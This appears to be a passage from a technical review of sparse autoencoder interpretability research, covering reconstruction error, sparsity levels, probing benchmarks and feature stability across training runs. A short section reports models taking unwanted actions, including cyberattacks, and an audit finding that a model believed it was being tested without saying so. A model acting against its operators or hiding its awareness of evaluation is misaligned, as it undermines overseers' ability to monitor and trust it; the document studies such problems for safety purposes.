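The SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful when compared with the new baselines. At layer 6, the artificial differences changed the predictions about as much as the SAE did, but the match varied considerably across layers, and Lee and Heimersheim say this variation still needs explaining. An SAE's error seems to be about as harmful as other realistic errors of the same size, but the model still predicts worse with the SAE inserted.

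### What the error contains

If a sparse autoencoder's errors were pure noise, nobody could predict them from the activations. Engels and colleagues tested this on three language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors, fitted linear predictors of the error on 150,000 and tested them on the rest.

Much of the error is systematic. The predictors explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, and larger SAEs did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Shrinkage can't be the main reason the error is predictable. A predictor that only reversed shrinkage would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1, but the actual similarity was about 0.5.

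Engels and colleagues use *nonlinear error* to mean the part of an SAE's error that a linear predictor can't recover. In the middle layers they examined, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, with the number of active features held fixed. If that trend continues, making SAEs larger won't eliminate it.

New SAEs were trained on each part of the error to test whether the nonlinear part consists of features that the original SAE has not learned yet. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, though the gap is small. Both parts matter to the model's predictions, which improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part added back to the reconstruction.

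A better search for the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small, non-sparse channel to the sparse autoencoder, which could carry the linearly predictable part of the error. This would improve the reconstruction, but whatever passed through the channel would not be separated into features that people could read.

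A list of active features may also miss how features combine. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features and compared them with real ones. Real activations typically sit on a plateau, a region where small changes barely affect the output. Matching the statistics and geometry of real feature combinations made the artificial activations more realistic, but they still lacked plateaus. The paper concludes that real activations are not just "bags of SAE latents" (features).

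### When too few features are active

*L0* is the average number of features active per token in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers often treat it as a free choice, because more active features reconstruct the activation better but are harder to read. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that each model has a correct L0 and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong features.

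A small example shows why. Suppose that out of every ten inputs, two contain only feature A, two contain only feature B, two contain both, and four contain neither. The features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, and the SAE may use only one feature per input. With the correct directions, it misses one feature whenever both are present, so its mean squared error is 0.2. Tilting each direction 22.5° towards the other makes the reconstruction slightly worse when a feature appears alone and much better when both appear. The mean squared error falls to 0.12, but neither learned direction matches a true feature any more.

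Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. One with an L0 of 18 learned many of them correctly but mixed others, and one with an L0 of 5 learned only mixtures. Yet the mean squared error of this last SAE was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary when it was also limited to an L0 of 5, so anyone choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one.

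In a smaller experiment with five features, the SAE started at the correct solution, but its L0 was set to 1.8 instead of the correct 2, and training moved it away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the SAE's directions for those four gained a positive component of that feature. When it tended not to occur with them, they gained a negative component. Similarly, in a language model, a feature for French poetry could include a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

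They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected reconstruction error. This happens because of correlations in the data, so SAEs trained with different seeds could well learn the same wrong mixtures of features.

Features learned wrongly early in training can be hard to correct later. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to the correct 11 still ended up with many wrong features, while one whose L0 started at 20 and came down to 11 recovered. A schedule that begins with strong sparsity and relaxes it later would therefore be risky.

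Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judge L0 indirectly, by how similar the feature directions are to one another. Mixing makes the directions more similar, and in the artificial data their average pairwise similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that predict properties from a few SAE features also did best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

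The figure of 200 is approximate. One of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The best L0 may also differ between features, since an SAE with an L0 of 750 appeared too dense for some features and too sparse for others.

Their result may help explain another finding by Lee and Heimersheim. Pushing GPT-2's activations along a feature direction changed the output more when the feature came from an SAE with a lower L0. This could mean that sparser SAEs find more important features. But pushing along a direction that mixes several correlated features would change all of them at once, which could also produce a larger effect. A large change in output therefore doesn't establish that a feature is one of the model's own.

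### Training on the model's output

Reconstruction error doesn't account for which parts of an activation affect the model's output, so Braun and colleagues introduced *end-to-end* SAEs in 2024. These are trained by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, running the remaining layers, and minimizing the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones. The SAE can then ignore parts of the activation that don't affect the output.

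But the model may reach the right predictions through different steps. Braun and colleagues therefore preferred a second version, which also penalizes differences in the activations of later layers. This version is faithful to some of the steps leading to the model's output, as well as to the output itself.

Lee and Heimersheim expected the features of end-to-end SAEs to affect the output more than those of ordinary SAEs. In GPT-2, the plain end-to-end features had the weakest effects of the three types. Features from the second end-to-end version had weaker effects than ordinary ones for small pushes, but the difference narrowed as the pushes grew. Lee and Heimersheim matched the SAEs by L0, with about 30 active features each, which may be unfair because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. They suspect that the plain version's directions are spread too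 evenly over the activation space.

Extending an end-to-end SAE's reconstruction error beyond its actual length also had an unusual effect. The model's output changed little at first, then suddenly changed a lot. This is consistent with training that steers errors into directions that have little effect on the output up to a certain distance.

### Tests on practical tasks

If an SAE's features are the concepts a model works with, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this, mostly on Gemma-2-9B, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or judging whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a probe to them. They compared these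 probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression.

One study tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had the standard methods. It chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured that method's accuracy on separate test data, with and without SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

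Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a small set of meaningful features should prevent a probe from learning noise. They reduced the training set to as few as 2 examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. Logistic regression also generally did better than SAE probes on test data that differed from the training data, such as text in another language.

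One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the altered data consisted of sentences in other languages. The probe used eight features, which a language model ranked by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. A feature for mentions of living rooms came first, and one for materials related to scientific experiments came last. Keeping only the top feature raised the score on the altered data by 0.024, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Readable features helped to find and remove some irrelevant ones, but this was not enough to beat the simpler method.

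Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that too low an L0 could explain disappointing results with SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 gave better probes, but most of their tests already used the highest L0 available for each dictionary size, so a low L0 may not explain all of the shortfall. Their study also measures how well probes detect a property, not whether the model uses the features. A probe on the raw activations can use information that the SAE dropped, so it could outperform a probe on the SAE's features even if those features were all genuine.

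In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems directly and measuring progress with experiments.

### Random models and random dictionaries

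Researchers often evaluate SAEs by *auto-interpretability*. One language model reads text on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. Another then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the score depends on how often the predictions are right.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied a control much like the weight test for saliency maps, training SAEs on models with random weights. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports results for Pythia open language models in a wide range of sizes, with the weights randomized in several ways. In many settings, SAEs had similar auto-interpretability scores and reconstruction errors whether the underlying model was random or trained.

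A transformer with random weights gives different words different activation vectors, so an SAE could find a feature for percent signs even though the model has learned nothing about them. A description of that feature would be accurate, but it would describe the text more than any learned computation. A high average score therefore isn't enough to show that an SAE has found what a model learned. Individual features of a trained model could still be real, and comparing trained and random models doesn't test whether changing those features has the predicted effect.

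*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained model and randomizes part of the SAE instead. One baseline fixes the feature directions at random values and trains the rest of the SAE, and another does the same with the encoder. Both were only modestly worse than fully trained SAEs at preserving the model's predictions. A third version, which lets the random directions change slightly during training, closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. On probing tasks using five features at a time, the gap between frozen and trained SAEs was only 3% to 8%.

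These baselines also show that stability can be misleading. If two laboratories fixed the same random directions, their dictionaries would match perfectly and still score reasonably well on the usual tests. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that even in ordinary training, reconstruction error levels off long before dictionaries from different seeds agree. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't single out one set of features. However, the random dictionaries came closest to matching ReLU SAEs, the oldest of the designs above, and newer designs might be harder to match.

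### Repairs and alternatives

Defenders of SAEs can argue that the failures come from particular training choices. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on squared weights to SAEs for Pythia-70M, mainly to make SAEs trained from different seeds agree more often. To test whether the features could steer the model, they added a feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote text. A second language model then judged whether the text had moved towards the feature's described meaning.

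The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. In this case, a stabilizing step improved both agreement between seeds and one measure of intervention faithfulness. However, about 90% of the dictionary's features stopped working, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. Of the 300 remaining features that Jedryszek and Crook sampled, 115 had no valid explanation, and the 13.0% excludes them. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn largely the same features, but they did not test one.

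Other researchers don't use a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata rejects the usual reason for training SAEs, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata reports that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, and presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis.

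In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons from a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, on safety tasks. They chose the neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with them worked about as well as trained methods.

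Neurons are part of the model, so for a given model they do not vary with an explanation tool's random seed, and all the neurons in a layer together reproduce its output exactly. But people can read only some of them, and any selection also leaves something out.

### The remainder in circuit diagrams

Researchers at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs* in 2025 to show how a language model answers one prompt. The nodes are mostly features, and the arrows show how much each node contributes to later features and to the answer. To draw the graph, researchers replace parts of the model with a sparse reconstruction similar to an SAE's. The reconstruction never matches those parts exactly, so they add the difference back in as *error nodes*.

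If a value in the model is 10 and the features account for 7, an error node supplies the other 3. With all the error nodes in place, the graph reproduces the model's answer exactly, however bad the features are, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness. An error node has arrows leading out but none leading in. A reader can see how much the unexplained part influenced the answer, but not what it represents or where it came from. The error values also apply to only one prompt.

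Error nodes at least show how much a sparse explanation leaves out. If most of the influence on an answer passes through them, the reader knows that the graph is incomplete. Engels and colleagues write that circuit analysis "currently relies on large noise terms". They tried to explain the errors of an SAE at one layer using SAEs for earlier parts of the model, but those SAEs predicted at most about 10% of the total error.

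Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, which it pursued by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need other ways to monitor them. Another is that models have carried out unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to find out why.

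*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer way to inspect a model's activations. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards only the reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the audit findings with independent methods.

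## Whether features that recur across training runs are real

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different random seeds can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well with different features. Many researchers therefore treat recurrence across runs as a test of whether a feature probably belongs to the model or is probably an accident of one run. How good this test is depends on why the runs agree. The activations may lead every run to the same features, or the runs may agree because researchers gave them all the same initialization.

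### How researchers match two dictionaries

Features have no fixed order, so feature 5 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. To compare two SAEs, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between every feature direction in one and every feature direction in the other. Random directions in activation space are nearly perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7 (an angle of about 46°) is far above chance.

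The simplest method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several features may then share one neighbour. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.2 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A features with B1, for an average similarity of 0.85. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity, which here pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 and lowers the average to 0.6.

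Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose match features across the dictionaries twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They call a feature *shared* only if both matchings give it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B uses this strict definition.

Other papers report the average similarity of all matched pairs, or 1 minus that average as a distance. The average isn't interchangeable with the share of features that pass the threshold. If seven features out of ten match perfectly and the other three have a similarity of 0.33, the average is 0.80 and 70% pass. If all ten have a similarity of 0.69, the average is 0.69 and none pass.

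### Different features from the same data

For their most detailed comparison, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 33,000 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Any two SAEs shared about 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. This proportion fell slowly as they added more SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

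Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The counterpart assigned to it in another SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but shouldn't be read as a complete list of the features a model uses.

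Overlap between runs fell with a larger dictionary or more features active at once, and rose with longer training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of activation data and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, but reconstruction was already close to the reference's with 5 million.

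Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it, under four conditions. Both SAEs must optimize the same objective, both samples must represent the same population, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the features. If several different sets of features are equally good, more data can't guarantee that both SAEs will find the same one.

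Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic that a unique solution exists. They want researchers to report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction error. Without that agreement, people have to label the features again after every run, and nobody can replicate a circuit built from features that appear only once. Anyone who uses SAE features to steer a model or remove knowledge from it also assumes that those features are well defined.

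They support their case with a theorem from the older field of dictionary learning. If every data point combines at most $k$ features, no two such combinations give the same vector, and the data cover enough combinations, only one dictionary can reproduce the data exactly, apart from the order and scale of its entries. The number of examples the theorem uses is

$$n = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

where $m$ is the dictionary size. With 16 features and 3 active at a time, this is 940,800. Their toy experiment used 50,000, and for a real SAE the number is astronomical. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem explains how agreement could arise without guaranteeing it.

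In the toy experiment, TopK SAEs recovered the known features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. When Song and colleagues gave TopK SAEs twice as many features as the data contained, the learned features still matched the true ones at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The extra features allowed several good approximations to the same true feature, and different runs kept different ones, so runs can agree poorly even when their features are accurate.

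Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80 on Pythia-160M. They chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so this is closer to the method's best result than to a typical one. Average similarity was 0.51 for the group of features that were active least often and 0.96 for the group active most often. Features with more similar directions also had more similar meanings. When a language model rated from 1 to 10 how closely the descriptions of matched features agreed, the least similar pairs averaged 1.7 and the most similar averaged 8.3.

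### Are TopK or L1 SAEs steadier?

Paulo and Belrose found that L1 SAEs were more stable across training runs than TopK SAEs, even with equal numbers of active features, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. Dead features, which never activate, may explain part of the conflict. They get little or no training signal, so training does not push them towards the same solution in each run, and they lower the average stability of the whole dictionary. The L1 SAEs of Song and colleagues had many features that were almost never active.

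Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide a third comparison, on GPT-2, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They call a feature *stable* if at least 95% of the other runs contain a close match (a decoder similarity of at least 0.7), and *unstable* if at most 5% do.

| SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
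| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

With about 60 active features, the L1 SAE was much more stable than the TopK SAE but left about 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for the TopK SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. But with 91 active features, nearly three times the TopK SAE's 32, the L1 SAE reconstructed almost as well and was still more stable, so worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain its stability.

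### Agreement from a shared starting point

SAEs trained on vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2, an image model, and found an average matched similarity of only about 0.5 between seeds. To address this, they proposed *archetypal SAEs*, which confine every decoder direction to the *convex hull* of the data, the set of all weighted averages of the data points with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For three points in a plane, the convex hull is the triangle between them.

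Averaging over millions of activations would be impractical, so the working version uses a smaller set of representative points, typically the centres of clusters found by the k-means algorithm. A relaxed variant also lets each direction move a short way outside the hull. Its dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \|\Lambda_i\|_2 \le \delta$$

where the rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, each row of $W$ contains one feature's weights, and $\Lambda_i$ is that feature's offset, with a maximum length of $\delta$. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs are about as stable as classical dictionary-learning methods, which are steadier than ordinary SAEs, and that the relaxed variant reconstructs as well as the best SAEs. They attribute the stability to the geometric constraint.

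Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the agreement between runs to their shared starting point. The public implementation places each feature exactly on one cluster centre and uses the same centres in every run, so the decoder dictionaries are identical before training begins, although the encoder weights differ. Agreement at the end may then mean only that the runs never moved far apart. It would be evidence about the method only if the runs *converged*, starting far apart and ending close together, which Brzozowski and Chung call "stabilization".

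Brzozowski and Chung tested for convergence by tracking the distance between two runs as they trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 50 million tokens from Pythia-160m. Each feature's distance was 1 minus its similarity to its nearest neighbour. Two ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts began far apart and ended at about 0.17. Two archetypal SAEs with the shared start stayed at about zero throughout. When the weights and offsets were randomized, the distance between archetypal runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35, so they did converge, but more slowly than the ordinary runs.

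A second experiment compared three kinds of SAE on Pythia-160m and on DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. Distance here is 1 minus the average similarity under one-to-one matching, and R² is the share of variance the reconstruction explains.

| SAE | Start | Distance, Pythia-160m | R², Pythia-160m | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.200 | 0.937 | 0.433 | 0.573 |
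| Archetypal | Shared | 0.170 | 0.758 | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 0.112 | 0.914 | 0.068 | 0.570 |

On both models, an ordinary SAE that starts from the cluster centres agreed better between runs than the archetypal SAE, so the constraint isn't needed for the stability. Switching off the constraint in the archetypal SAE gave the same numbers as the bottom row, because the two procedures are then equivalent.

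The distances in the table also measure different things. The 0.200 is how close runs came after starting far apart at random, while 0.170 and 0.112 are how far runs drifted apart from a shared start. On Pythia-160m, the runs drifted further apart with the constraint, which also raised the unexplained variance from 8.6% to 24.2%.

### Cosine similarity and the average activation

Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with cosine similarity, which compares directions from the origin. A network's activations often cluster around an average far from the origin. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves them pointing in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. Features close to the average activation therefore have a high cosine similarity regardless of how they differ.

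The cluster centres had an average pairwise similarity of 0.36 on Pythia-160m and 0.30 on DINOv2. Subtracting the average activation reduced both to about zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized their data, which would remove this similarity, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average in their own experiments, so this issue doesn't affect the comparison of starting points.

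Their evidence is limited to one layer of one language model and one class of images. They used the reference settings without searching for better ones, and longer training might change the order of the results. All the archetypal runs used the same cluster centres, so they don't show how much the dictionary would change if k-means ran with a new seed. The critique also doesn't rule out the other benefits that Fel and colleagues report, such as features that separate artificially mixed images more cleanly.

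Starting SAEs from the same seed lets two teams reuse each other's feature labels, but it can also make agreement between the SAEs look like evidence that the features are real. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think another group's success in matching Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this choice.

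Training runs that start from different random weights usually still have something in common. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all fed the data to every run in the same order. Using the same order isolates the effect of the starting weights, but probably also makes the dictionaries easier to match.

### Training changes that help runs converge

Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty, which left only 1,699 of 16,384 features working, also made runs with random starts agree more often. Strictly shared features rose from under 2% to about 35% of live features, which exclude those whose encoder and decoder directions barely agree. The number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, so most of the increase in the percentage came from the smaller total.

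Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller ordinary SAE would do about as well. Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more across training runs, even without any penalty, supports this. Jedryszek and Crook attribute the higher steering success to pruning because, at the sparsity level used for steering, the surviving features' directions were no more distinct from one another than before.

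Pruning can raise a success rate without creating better features. If these rates hold across the whole dictionaries, the 8.0% rate with the penalty (counting unexplained features as failures) gives about 140 successful features, while the 6.3% rate without it gives about 1,000. Many of the 1,000 may be near-duplicates or have succeeded by chance, but the penalty could still leave someone who wants to steer many different concepts worse off.

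*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) makes the runs agree more without discarding features. It forces each feature's encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$ to satisfy $e \cdot d = 1$. This helps because the feature is then reconstructed at full strength. If an activation is exactly $3d$, and we ignore the constant terms, the encoder outputs $3(e \cdot d) = 3$ and the decoder returns $3d$. If $e \cdot d$ were 0.5, the decoder would return only $1.5d$.

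In ordinary SAEs, many features have a product near 1, but a second group has values near zero. The second group tends to be harder to interpret and less likely to recur. To enforce the constraint, training adjusts a free vector $z$ and adds whatever multiple of $d$ brings the product to 1:

$$e = z + \frac{1 - z \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\, d$$

Brzozowski and Chung tested this on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. With equal numbers of active features, aligned SAEs generally reconstructed activations better and preserved more of the model's ability to predict text. Almost none of their features were dead, compared with about 20% in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 entries. On Gemma, aligned SAEs trained from different seeds also had more similar dictionaries throughout training.

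This is a clear case of stability and reconstruction improving together. Some of the gain in stability may come from having fewer dead features, because the stability score is an average over every feature in the dictionary. One test of practical use gave mixed results. In this test, researchers delete the SAE features that carry a misleading cue, such as a person's gender, and check whether a separate classifier can still identify the person's profession. Aligned training did better throughout on Pythia, but on Gemma ordinary training did slightly better with 110 or fewer active features.

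### What the unstable features contain

For their main study, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. The average was about 75% of the SAEs, but few features were near it. Most recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Longer training reduced this unstable group to about 8% after 10 billion tokens, where it levelled off.

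Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and word fragments. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. On average, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable features on 0.44%.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the features mattered by removing groups of them from the reconstruction, inserting the result into GPT-2, and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. They removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to both reconstruction and prediction, even though it should have deleted more activations (4 × 0.18 = 0.72, compared with 0.44). Stable features were more often strongly active, which may explain part of the difference.

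An unstable feature may still describe something reproducible. Suppose one SAE divides a three-dimensional region of activation space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another SAE uses

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

Each set consists of mutually perpendicular directions, and both sets span the same space, but no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. Every feature would therefore fail the 0.7 test, even though the two SAEs cover exactly the same region.

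Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of such regions in GPT-2. The unstable features of each SAE occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions from one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. In a simulation with 100 known features, they placed 20 in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run, but those 20 recurred in only about a quarter. They don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. When one does, its label is unreliable, but the region it belongs to may still be worth studying.

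Gerasimov and colleagues also used the recurring features to build a new SAE. They pooled the dictionaries of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 features most likely to recur. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on standard benchmarks. It was more stable because they had selected its features for recurrence, so the evidence of convergence comes from the original runs. Further training also made some of its features less likely to recur, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction. The result shows that a stable dictionary can reconstruct well, but building one this way requires training several SAEs first.

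### Predicting stability from one run

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) look for a way to identify recurring features with less compute. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. They then tested whether a simple classifier could predict stability from six statistics of a single run, such as how often the feature was active and how much removing it increased the reconstruction error.

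With 64 features active at a time, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.869, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. Activation frequency alone gave an AUROC of only 0.610. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was *neighbour crowding*, the average similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

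Lim and colleagues expected isolated features to recur most, because there are many ways to place directions in a crowded region, but they found that crowded features recurred most. A crowded feature might pass the 0.7 test just because the other dictionary has many directions nearby, so they also compared when the matched features were active. A feature's correlation with its match was typically 0.90, while its correlation with the second-best candidate was close to zero. The matches therefore seem to be real counterparts.

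The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models did. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, but only after the statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's own ranges. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. Predicting which features will recur also doesn't increase how many do. With 256 features active at a time, only 3.4% of the dictionary's features were stable, compared with 64% when 64 were active.

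### Why recurrence doesn't prove causal use

Suppose a network's activations vary strongly along a direction that no later layer uses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that left out this direction would have a large reconstruction error, so SAEs from different training runs would consistently learn it. The feature would be stable, but changing it would have no effect on the network's output.

Training runs can also converge on the same mistake, such as the mixtures of correlated features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in SAEs with too few active features.

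Recurrence still helps show whether a feature depends on what the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Measuring recurrence therefore revealed the lack of learned structure, which automatic descriptions can miss. But this control can't show that a trained network uses a feature for a given task, because the network may hold learned information that it doesn't use, as the work on probes shows.

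Only interventions can provide evidence that a network uses a feature. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features, the stable ones were more important to GPT-2's predictions on average. This doesn't show that any particular stable feature has the effect its description implies. Similarly, Lim and colleagues note that their matched pairs of features respond to the same text but may not play the same causal role.

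A study of physics networks suggests that the causal effects of features could be more stable than the features. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained small networks to solve equations such as the heat equation, then trained three SAEs on each network. Matched features had an average similarity of only 0.35, and 1% to 2% exceeded 0.7. The researchers subtracted a feature's contribution from the last hidden layer and recorded where in space and time the network's solution changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the domain, compared with 59% when they removed principal components instead.

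Patil and colleagues argue that this concentration is stable even though the features are not, and so belongs to the network. Their evidence is weak. They compared networks trained from different seeds, and their procedure takes the intervention features from only one of the three SAEs. They report a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their results list values from 0.11 to 0.33, which may also include differences between physical quantities.

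The intervention also provides limited evidence, because the network's output is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Removing a feature changes the solution at each point by the feature's activation there times a constant. The effect is concentrated where the feature is active, and a sparsity penalty encourages features to be active in few places. Repeating the intervention with all three SAEs on the same network would at least test whether different dictionaries lead to the same causal conclusions.

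## What averaging over runs, methods and inputs preserves

When several runs of a tool disagree, researchers often average the results. The average is usually steadier than a single run, but it may not match any of them. Suppose a dataset has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal because two sensors record the same temperature. Model A outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, while Model B does the reverse. Both give the same answer on every example in the dataset, so training could produce either one.

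The gradient is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so the average is (½, ½). This is the correct gradient for a combined model that outputs the mean of A's and B's answers, but it is wrong for both A and B. If both sensors read 4 and the second then fails and reads 0, the average gradient implies that the output will fall by 2. The combined model's output does fall by 2, but A's doesn't change and B's falls by 4.

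The general rule follows from the linearity of differentiation. For $K$ models,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla f_k(x) = \nabla\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\right)$$

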